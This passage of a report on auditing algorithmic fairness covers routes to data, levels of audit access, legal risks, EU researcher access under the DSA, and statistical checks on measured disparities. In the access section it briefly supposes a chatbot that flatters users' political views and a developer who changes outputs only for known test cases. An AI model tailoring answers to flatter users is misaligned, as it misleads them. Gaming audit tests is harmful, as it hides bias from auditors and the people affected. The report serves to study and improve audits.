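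Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) had earlier surveyed 152 people involved in auditing or related work for *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Ojewale and colleagues describe all 152 as audit practitioners, but only 56 had ever taken part in an audit. They also report that 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, while only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. These percentages appear to be based on the 56 people with audit experience, and the 62% was calculated by subtracting the 38% who said they used no pre-built tools.

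In the same survey, 58% of auditors working under contract and 50% of those with no contract reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, while nobody who audited their own employer's systems did. The first two groups had at most 16 and 11 members respectively, so the difference between them means little, but a contract evidently didn't guarantee access. Across all types of auditor, 17 of 43 lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions, which even the simplest fairness metric requires.

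### Routes to the data

Each way of getting data tends to provide some data columns and omit others. The last column of the table follows from the metrics' definitions.

| Route | Model's output | Ground truth | Sensitive attribute | Metrics the auditor can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | If the agency keeps it | Sometimes, from other records | If the agency keeps it | All the basic ones, if all three columns arrive |
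| Paired tests and simulated accounts | Yes, for invented people | No | Yes, chosen by the auditor | Selection rates for the invented people |
| Scraping | Only what is on public pages | Rarely | Rarely | Each group's share of the visible results |
| Data donation | What volunteers saw | If volunteers can report it | If volunteers state it | Selection rates, and sometimes error rates, among volunteers |
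| Company interfaces | Yes, if the auditor can query the model | If the auditor brings labelled test data | If the auditor brings labelled test data | All the basic ones, on the auditor's test data |
| Voluntary cooperation | If the company agrees | If the company has it and agrees | If the company has it and agrees | Up to all of them |
| Compelled access | If the law covers it | If the company has it | If the company has it | Up to all of them |

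#### Public-records requests

For its COMPAS investigation, ProPublica used public records to get defendants' risk scores, race and later criminal charges. Public records requests work best for government systems, since a private lender usually has no duty to answer them.

If an agency refuses to release individual records for privacy reasons, the auditor can ask for a table of counts like the one the Dutch human-rights institute used. With only counts, the auditor can't check individual records for errors or divide the groups further.

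#### Paired tests and simulated accounts

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a detail, such as a first name, that signals a sensitive attribute. For example, an auditor might send a hiring system 500 pairs of invented CVs, with one CV in each pair using a name common in one ethnic group and the other using a name common in another.

| | B shortlisted | B rejected |
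|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 110 pairs | 40 pairs |
| A rejected | 10 pairs | 340 pairs |

The system shortlists 150 of the A versions (30%) and 120 of the B versions (24%), a gap of 6 percentage points. In 50 pairs it shortlists only one version, and in 40 of those it chooses A. Since only the name differs within a pair, the auditor has good evidence that the name affects the result. Records of real applicants rarely support such a direct conclusion, because real people differ in many ways.

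A test with invented applicants provides no ground truth, because they never do the job. The auditor therefore can't calculate true positive rates, false positive rates or precision. The test can also miss indirect discrimination. If both versions of an application have the same postcode, a system that ignores names but penalises certain postcodes will treat them identically, even if it rejects many more real applicants from one group.

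Auditors also use simulated accounts to test websites that respond to a user's behaviour. They use software such as Selenium to run a browser under several invented profiles and record what the site shows each one. A government auditor warned Ojewale and colleagues that altered inputs may not be realistic combinations for a system's actual users. A difference in results between invented users therefore shows that the system can treat people differently, but not how often it does so in practice.

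#### Scraping

Scraping means using software to copy information from web pages. It captures what a system shows to the public but usually not the people it left out, so researchers usually can't calculate selection rates from scraped data alone. Suppose a scraper collects 100 profiles that a freelance marketplace recommends, and 30 belong to women. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men were eligible, the selection rates are 3% for women and 7% for men. If 300 women and 700 men were eligible, the same 100 profiles give a rate of 10% for both groups, and demographic parity holds.

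An auditor can sometimes fill this gap by scraping the whole directory of freelancers. But the directory may not state anyone's sex, so the auditor would have to infer it, with the same kinds of error that company teams face. Scraping also won't show whether a recommended freelancer did good work, unless the site publishes reviews and the auditor accepts them as ground truth.

#### Data donation

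With data donation, volunteers share what a system showed them, as in Mozilla's YouTube Regrets and Citizen Browser, a project by the news organisation The Markup. Donated data come from real users, who can also state their own race or age. Sometimes they can supply ground truth too. For instance, people who donate recordings from a voice assistant can say whether it understood them, so an auditor can compare error rates between groups.

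The results describe only the volunteers. If the older volunteers are unusually keen users of technology, the auditor may underestimate how badly a product serves older people in general.

#### Company interfaces

Some companies provide an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to their systems. If the API lets auditors query a model, they can test it on their own data. To audit a system that predicts people's sex from photographs, for example, they could submit photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity they already know and calculate any of the basic metrics. The results would hold for the test photographs but not necessarily for the company's customers.

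Other interfaces only supply copies of public posts, so an auditor gets much the same data fields as from scraping. These interfaces have become harder to use. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A UK expert taskforce found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

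The company also sets the terms of access. It often requires auditors to describe their study in advance, which could give it time to change what they will see. In Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue, for-profit organisations built 75% of the tools that work through operators' channels, compared with 19% of the tools for independent data collection. One journalist wanted a compulsory, standard interface that would let researchers test different user profiles and locations.

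#### Voluntary cooperation

A cooperative company can provide all three columns and its code. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe an audit of pymetrics, which screens job candidates for employers. Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors, examined the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. Critics objected when pymetrics promoted the study as a third-party audit, because pymetrics had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of an audit and requiring readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

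*Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to similar problems in other industries, where the audited company may choose, pay or employ the auditor. A civil-society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. If so, published audits of this kind will tend to make the industry look better than it is, even if each one is accurate.

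#### Compelled access

A law, regulator or court can require a company to hand over data. This is the most promising way to get ground truth and sensitive attributes from a private company, but an order to release existing records can't supply information the company never collected, such as people's race. Auditors may therefore still have to add inferred or donated data.

### How much access an audit needs

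Auditors disagree about whether testing a system from outside is enough. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it isn't. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors send inputs to a system and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings.
- White-box access covers all of the inner workings, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and lets auditors train the model further.
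- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

Critics of black-box audits object mainly that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss failures that other inputs would reveal. A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests can make this worse by changing only the outputs for the test cases.

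White-box access can provide stronger evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably can't adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could similarly check whether a classifier can predict an applicant's sex from a hiring model's internal calculations.

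That check could establish only demographic parity. If the calculations carry no information about sex, men and women will have equal selection rates, as demographic parity requires, but their error rates can still differ, as they did in the tutoring example when the model ignored sex.

Outside-the-box information can help auditors decide what to test. For instance, if the company trained a system on judgements from an unrepresentative group, auditors can look for the biases that group is likely to hold. Auditors can also use documentation to find out whether a disparity came from the training data or from a developer's decision.

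Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard. The company could run the auditors' analyses on its own servers without releasing the weights, or auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts could also impose confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

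A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues took the opposing view, saying that inside access "can actually be a trap" because auditors see so little from inside. The journalist preferred to analyse outputs, because they are what affects people's lives. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, meaning one whose results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. It leaves open when auditors need more.

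Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people whether bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes without considering a system's code and methodology. 74% of all respondents disagreed, compared with 38% of auditors who had no contract with the audited company and 33% of companies' own auditors. Auditing experience may make people more willing to rely on outputs, but both groups of auditors were very small.

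The journalist has the better argument about calculating fairness metrics, because the metrics don't depend on a model's internals. External auditors most often need outside-the-box data from a company, especially outcomes and demographic details. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when an auditor wants to explain a disparity or certify that no serious one exists. In either case, auditors should follow Casper and colleagues' advice to state what access they had, so that readers can judge what the audit might have missed.

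### Legal risk and retaliation

Auditors who collect data without permission may break a platform's terms of service. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising algorithm with a data-donation tool called Ad Observer. According to Ojewale and colleagues, Facebook first suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to do so. It dropped that explanation after the FTC called it inaccurate.

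American auditors also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a law against unauthorised access to computers. It lists no exemptions for public-interest research, and auditors find it hard to tell which methods a court might consider unauthorised. Facebook used the word "unauthorized" several times when explaining why it had closed the Ad Observer accounts. Privacy law, including Europe's GDPR, is another concern for anyone collecting data about individuals.

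The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the CFAA in Sandvig v. Barr, a case about researchers who wanted to test algorithms using false accounts. A federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination doesn't violate the CFAA. But a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts were still divided and that people doing this work constantly faced the possibility of prosecution.

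The fear of legal action burdens researchers even if nobody sues. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the amount of legal work needed to get a single tool running was "insane". Large newsrooms may be able to afford this work, but a small campaign group may drop the project or choose a safer method that supplies less data. Some organisations hire outsiders to audit their systems partly because they worry about their own liability.

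That journalist thought a CFAA exemption would be more useful than the official access to platform data that the EU was promising. An exemption would let auditors choose their own methods without asking the company or telling it their plans. But it would protect only the collection of data that outsiders can reach. It would not give auditors a lender's repayment records, and on its own it would not stop a platform from closing their accounts. Auditors would benefit from both reforms, because an exemption would make outputs easier to collect, while access laws could supply the missing ground truth and sensitive attributes.

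### Researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The most ambitious attempt to make companies give researchers data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It covers very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and Booking.com among their operators, and notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the covered services in August 2026. The law does not cover systems such as a bank's lending model or a court's risk score, so it would not have helped ProPublica investigate COMPAS.

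The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two forms of access:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Where they apply | To the platform | To a national regulator |
| What they can get | Data that anyone can see on the platform | Other data the platform holds |
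| When they get an answer | "Without undue delay" | Normally within 80 working days |

Under both, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need. The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include harm to the right to non-discrimination, so a fairness audit can qualify. A newspaper or campaign group would generally need a partner at a university or research institute to obtain non-public data.

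#### How a request for non-public data works

Researchers apply through an online portal, which opened in October 2025. They can submit to the regulator in their own country or the one where the platform has its EU base, but the second always makes the decision. This gives Ireland an unusually large role. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

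If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the form of access. The platform may have to transfer the data or let researchers analyse them in a secure computing environment. It can't restrict which analytical software the researchers use, so they should be able to use Fairlearn or another toolkit even if the data never leave the platform.

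The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, for instance because the data don't exist. Commercial secrecy can justify stricter security but is not automatically a reason to refuse. The platform can also propose mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision on the amendment. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide from 2026, researchers may lose their access at any time.

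#### Results so far

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Four months later they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns summarised on 16 September (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

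One rejected application shows how demanding the process is. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer asked for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down for failing five of seven conditions:

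- They hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.
- They hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They hadn't shown that they met the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They hadn't adequately justified the data and time periods they requested.
- They hadn't explained sufficiently which results they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

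Goanta and Iamnitchi treated the application like one for a research grant, but concluded that it was really a legal procedure. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from the start. They admit that they applied too early, before the regulators had issued much of their guidance, so later applicants may do better. They accept that access to such sensitive data should require a lot of proof.

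Other obstacles will remain after the first approvals. Weller noted that researchers must apply to each platform separately and that the catalogues in which platforms should list their available data are still superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data" and that platforms favour a narrow meaning, such as anonymous totals in predefined datasets. Totals can be enough for a fairness audit if they separate the groups, decisions and outcomes, but they are of little use if they omit one of these.

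Platforms have also resisted sharing public data. The Commission has fined X under the DSA after proceedings that covered, among other issues, its failure to give researchers access. In October 2025, it reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on researcher access. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reported on 16 July that the Commission had accepted X's plan to comply and given the company six months to carry it out.

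The journalist who preferred a CFAA exemption had predicted that platforms would find ways to make official access useless. The disputes over public data give this some support. It is too early to tell for non-public data, because regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September, so platforms had none to obstruct.

Researchers requesting data for a fairness audit under Article 40(4) would need to word their request carefully. For example, they might suspect that a platform wrongly removes more posts by speakers of one dialect than another. If they ask only for removed posts, they can have people review them and calculate what share were removed by mistake. To calculate the false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that the platform removed, they also need a sample of the posts it left up. If the platform has never recorded which dialect its users speak, the researchers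 will have to label the posts by dialect themselves.

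## Checking whether a measured disparity is reliable

A toolkit will calculate a disparity from almost any table with the right columns, even if the table covers too few people or records the wrong outcome. The main problems to check for are these:

| Problem | How it shows | Who meets it more often |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people in a group | A wide confidence interval | Outsiders, who usually have less data |
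| Many small groups | A large gap between the best and worst groups, even if the model treats all of them alike | Insiders with detailed demographic data |
| An unstable model | A different gap after retraining | Insiders and methods researchers |
| Wrong ground truth | A second measure of the outcome gives a different answer | Both, but outsiders can rarely check |
| A software fault | Group counts that don't add up, or a hand calculation that disagrees | Both |
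| Unrepresentative or incomplete data | Totals that don't match independent figures | Outsiders |
| Selective choice of metric or grouping | A good result that disappears under another reasonable choice | Insiders |

### Sampling error

Suppose a hiring model selects 150 of 500 applicants from one group and 10 of 40 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, and their ratio of 0.83 passes the American four-fifths (80%) rule. If the model had selected nine people from the smaller group instead of ten, the ratio would have been 0.75 and the model would have failed.

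A confidence interval shows how much of a result could be due to chance. If many analysts collected data in the same way and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The usual formula for a ratio of selection rates is:

exp[ ln(r) ± 1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂) ]

Here r is the ratio, x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people selected, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. In the example, the square root is √(1/10 − 1/40 + 1/150 − 1/500) = 0.28, and the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.45. The model might select the smaller group about half as often as the larger one or nearly one and a half times as often, so we can't tell from the data whether it passes.

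Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/10, because the model selected only ten people from the smaller group. With a hundred times as many people in both groups and the same rates, the interval would be 0.79 to 0.88. That would be enough to show that the selection rates differ, but not to tell whether the ratio is above 0.80.

For the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives this approximate 95% interval:

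(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

In the hiring example, the smaller group's selection rate could be anywhere from 19 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than the larger group's. The 21-point gap in COMPAS false positive rates has a much narrower interval, from 18 to 25 points, so chance can't explain the disparity ProPublica reported.

Wang advises calculating an interval for the gap between two groups. A common mistake is to calculate an interval for each group instead and conclude that the groups don't differ if the intervals overlap. Suppose a model selects 30% of 400 people in one group and 37% of 400 in another. The separate intervals are 25.5% to 34.5% and 32.3% to 41.7%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference is 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, which excludes zero.

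Some groups are too small to show a statistically significant disparity, however badly the model treats them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how small in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a ten-person group before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if the model rejects all of them. If the model treated the group like everyone else, the chance of it rejecting all 35 would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

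Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds such as 0.80 with a test that adapts to group size. If at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the group, the test uses a standard large-sample formula. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the data, and simulates the range of plausible gaps. The hiring example would need the Bayesian version.

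A significance test is better than a fixed threshold for judging whether a gap could be due to chance, but a company shouldn't base its decision on the test alone. With a million people in each group, selection rates of 30.0% and 30.2% differ significantly, though the gap may not matter to anyone. A serious gap in a small group may not be statistically significant. Wang recommends reporting the size of the gap with its interval, and considering precautions if the result is uncertain but the potential harm is serious.

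The four-fifths rule is also losing official support in the United States. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from the federal hiring rules on 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, and National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026.

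### Intervals in Fairlearn and Fairness Indicators

Fairlearn v0.10.0 introduced confidence intervals estimated by bootstrapping. The software draws rows at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It calculates the metric on that dataset and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval.

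Users set the number of repetitions, the percentiles and a random seed, which makes the result repeatable. The example in Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* uses 18 people and 100 repetitions. One group has a selection rate of 71%, with an interval of 50% to 89%. That interval runs from the 15.9th to the 84.1st percentile, so it covers only the middle 68% of results. Someone who copies the code and wants a 95% interval must change the percentiles to 0.025 and 0.975. More repetitions would also help, because with only 100, each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three extreme results.

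By default, Fairlearn calculates the difference as the highest group rate minus the lowest, which can't be negative, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest, which can't exceed 1. In the hiring example, a bootstrap interval for the ratio would stop at 1, hiding the possibility that the model favours the smaller group. An interval for the difference that lies entirely above zero is also weak evidence of a real gap, because almost every resampled dataset will have some gap. An analyst comparing two groups can avoid both problems by always subtracting the rates in the same order.

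Fairness Indicators can also calculate intervals, but the sample settings in TensorFlow's guide have them turned off. The underlying library originally used a form of bootstrapping. According to its release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, the developers changed the default to the jackknife, which could be up to ten times faster. The jackknife divides the data into parts and recalculates the metric with one part left out each time. The developers also cut the number of parts from 100 to 20, accepting less accurate intervals so that the method would work on smaller groups.

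### Gaps among many small groups

Even if a model works equally well for everyone, chance will push each group's measured accuracy a little above or below the true value. Subtracting the lowest result from the highest compares the group that chance lowered most with the group it raised most. This gap grows when there are more groups and fewer people in each.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% for everyone and a team tests it on 5,000 people, divided into equal groups. On average, chance alone would produce roughly these gaps:

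| Number of groups | People in each | Gap between highest and lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 500 | 6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 28 points |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found an upward bias of this kind in six ways of summarising disparities, including the maximum-minus-minimum difference that Fairlearn uses. A team could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because the data has fewer people per language than per age band.

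The researchers recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected variance = true variance + average of the groups' sampling variances

An analyst can estimate each group's sampling variance as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the group's measured accuracy and n is its size, and subtract the average from the measured variance between groups. If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured variance will average about 0.0032, so the corrected variance will average about zero.

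Bootstrapping requires a second correction. The original sample already contains random error, and resampling adds more, which nearly doubles the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of four situations and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

| Situation | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
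| Equal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also trained a model on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records from 1994 and is often used to test methods for predicting income. The uncorrected intervals indicated differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups. With both corrections, the intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

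The corrected variance measures how much groups differ overall, but it doesn't identify the group that fares worst. To identify that group, a team needs a separate result and interval for each group. However, testing many groups produces false alarms. If there are no real disparities, 100 independent tests at the 5% level will produce about five significant results by chance.

Wang describes two kinds of correction. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with five tests, a 5% threshold becomes 1% for each. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no disparity, from smallest to largest. Each p-value's limit is the tolerated share of false alarms multiplied by its position in the list and divided by the number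 of tests. The method finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that result and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and the team tolerates 10% false alarms. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the first three groups count as findings. Bonferroni's 1% threshold would keep only the first.

Lum and colleagues warn that dropping the small groups, though it would make the statistics easier, could further marginalise the people in them. A company can often collect more data on those groups, but an independent researcher may have to report that the result is inconclusive.

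### Results that change when the model is retrained

Most teams split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. A different split produces a slightly different model and a different disparity, and a confidence interval for one model doesn't cover that uncertainty.

For *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues trained several kinds of model on five datasets, randomly dividing each dataset into training and test sets ten times. The fairness metrics varied widely between divisions. One dataset had only 118 people, which left about 39 for each test, so sampling error must explain part of the variation. The researchers recommend reporting results from several divisions instead of one.

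Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) concluded in *FairPrep* that much of the instability in earlier studies came from not tuning the models' hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. A team that sees unstable results should therefore check its tuning before blaming the data.

Even when overall results look stable, decisions about individuals may not be. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 made the same prediction for one defendant, but they split evenly over another, whose fate would depend on which model the developer happened to use. To measure this, the researchers calculated the chance that two models agree about a person:

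self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict one outcome and B₁ the other. If 101 models split 90 to 11, the score is 0.80. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, the lowest possible. In a test with another type of model, the score was below 0.7 for about half the people in the COMPAS data and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter.

Cooper and colleagues then combined many models and made no prediction when the models disagreed too much. Disparities in error rates almost disappeared on most of the standard datasets they tested, even though they used no mitigation algorithm. They concluded that many published findings of unfairness on these datasets may reflect the choice of a few unstable models.

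This result is a serious warning for methods researchers, but it doesn't show that the commercial COMPAS score is fair, because Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on the data, while ProPublica tested the scores defendants had received. Declining to predict also leaves the hardest cases for someone else to decide. The simpler version of the method would have declined to predict in almost half the cases in the COMPAS data.

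Choices about preparing the data can also affect the measured disparity. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) used US census data to predict whether people had public health insurance. The researchers listed nine design decisions, such as whether to include race, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off, and trained a model for every combination, 61,440 in all. This method is called a multiverse analysis. The models' equalized odds difference ranged from 0, meaning perfect equality, to 1, the worst possible value. Many models with similar overall performance had very different disparities.

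Some of that range probably comes from very small groups. The smallest racial category was only 0.01% of the data, so a few errors could change its rates a lot. But the main patterns were similar when the researchers repeated the whole analysis with five other random seeds. The choice of how to divide the data had the most influence, and its effect depended strongly on the cut-off.

Researchers can make such choices without readers noticing. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compared nine articles that used the same bank marketing dataset. Most treated age as the sensitive attribute but prepared it differently, which changed the groups' base rates. Disparities reported in two papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both papers used the same dataset.

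Company teams and methods researchers face these problems more often than external auditors, who usually test one finished model. A team can retrain its model with, say, 20 random seeds and report the range of disparities. If only some of the models pass the team's fairness test, choosing one because it passed is risky, since it may do worse on new data.

### Errors in the ground truth

Repeating a test won't reveal that the recorded outcome is wrong. The best-known example is the care-management system described earlier, which was less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this system, which was meant to find patients who needed extra care but predicted how much their care would cost.

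Spending is a convenient substitute for need because insurers record it for everyone and sick people generally cost more, but it understated Black patients' need. They generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

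A toolkit could miss this. Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients have a high need for care, and 80 of those white patients and 50 of those Black patients also have high costs. The model flags exactly those 130 people.

| Outcome used as ground truth | True positive rate, white patients | True positive rate, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | 100% | 100% |
| High need | 80% | 50% |

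With cost as the ground truth, the model satisfies equalized odds perfectly. The 30-point gap appears only when the analyst uses a different outcome.

Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because they had unusually good access through a hospital that used the software. They had the risk scores, the model's inputs, the outcome it was predicting, and the patients' medical records, which provided measures of health that didn't depend on spending. Someone with only the scores and the costs would have found little wrong. The researchers later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure.

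Company practitioners are better placed than outside researchers to check whether a disparity holds under a second outcome measure, because they can usually link several kinds of record. A lender could compare missed payments with final losses, and an employer could compare managers' ratings with sales. If the disparity changes substantially, the team needs to decide which outcome is closer to what it cares about. Outside researchers who rely on the company's outcome data will also reproduce any errors in it, so they should request a second outcome where one exists. The sensitive attribute can be wrong too, especially if it was inferred from names and addresses.

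### Faults in the software

Toolkits contain bugs. For example, Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* release notes list a fix for bootstrapping when some people's sensitive attribute is missing. Missing values are common in demographic data, so users could plausibly have run into this bug. It is unclear from the notes whether they would have gotten an error message or a wrong confidence interval.

Some basic metrics in Oracle's toolkit, Guardian AI, gave incomplete results when users turned off the option that combines the comparisons between groups into one number, according to Oracle's *Release Notes*. An analyst might turn this option off to see each group separately. Oracle fixed the fault in December 2023, eight weeks after the first release. In April 2024, it replaced the metrics it had taken from AI Fairness 360 with its own, to make them faster. An upgrade can therefore change the code behind a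 metric even if the metric's name stays the same.

A test on the COMPAS counts will catch many wrong formulas, but it has only two groups and no missing values, so a better test adds a third group and a few blank entries. The analyst should also check that the group sizes add up to the number of rows and that every expected group appears in the results. Company practitioners who run assessments automatically should repeat the test after each upgrade, since it's possible that nobody will look closely at the output.

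### Problems with outsiders' data

Volunteers who are unusually keen on technology can greatly distort an audit of donated data. Suppose a voice assistant fails on 5% of requests from older users who are keen on technology and 30% of requests from other older users. If 40% of older users are keen, the true failure rate is 20%. If 90% of the older volunteers in an audit are keen, the measured rate will be 7.5%. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct the error.

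If the auditor knows which volunteers are keen and how common such people are among all users, the auditor can correct the error by weighting the results. Company practitioners can have unrepresentative samples too, and TensorFlow warns that test data that doesn't reflect a product's real users can produce deceptively good fairness metrics.

Tests with invented people have a different weakness. The paired test described earlier found a 6-point gap in shortlisting across 500 pairs of CVs, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points. That interval assumes the pairs are independent. If the auditor made them by putting 50 pairs of names on each of ten basic CVs, the test contains much less information than 500 independent pairs would, because one odd CV could affect 50 results. Wang recommends calculating the result for each basic CV and reporting how many basic CVs there were. When bootstrapping,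 the auditor should resample the basic CVs, keeping all the pairs made from each one together.

The profiles may also be unrealistic. A CV that lists a senior job but no earlier experience might trigger a rule that affects few real applicants. An auditor can reduce this risk by basing the profiles on real CVs, used with permission, or by asking recruiters to pick out implausible profiles.

Companies can also change a system without telling the auditor. Suppose a system accepts 30% of applicants from both groups in March and, after an update, 40% from both in April. An auditor who tests one group in March and the other in April will find a 10-point gap that comes entirely from the update. To avoid this, auditors can test the groups together in random order and resubmit a few identical applications throughout the audit to detect changes.

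If the system did change, the auditor can still use a permutation test. The test shuffles the group labels at random many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. Wang suggests shuffling only within the same period, so that a change over time isn't mistaken for a difference between groups.

Researchers need to check data even when it comes from the company itself. In September 2021, The New York Times reported that Facebook had given misinformation researchers incomplete data about how people interacted with posts and links. Facebook had told them that the data covered all its American users, but it left out about half, those who hadn't engaged enough with political pages for Facebook to estimate their political leanings.

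Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had published on its most viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. The omission was especially damaging because the missing users differed from the others in political engagement, which mattered to the research. A confidence interval would not have revealed the omission, however large the dataset.

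Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing a company's data with its public reports, its regulatory filings or data from volunteers. They should also ask how many records the company removed and why. If they can't reconcile the totals, the result may describe only the people the company chose to include.

### Choosing the result that looks best

Insiders can calculate a disparity in many ways before anyone else sees it. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their 61,440 models in 28 ways, without changing the models or their predictions. They always used the equalized odds difference as the metric, and varied only whether to combine minority groups, whether to leave out small ones, and which part of the population to test, such as one county or only US citizens.

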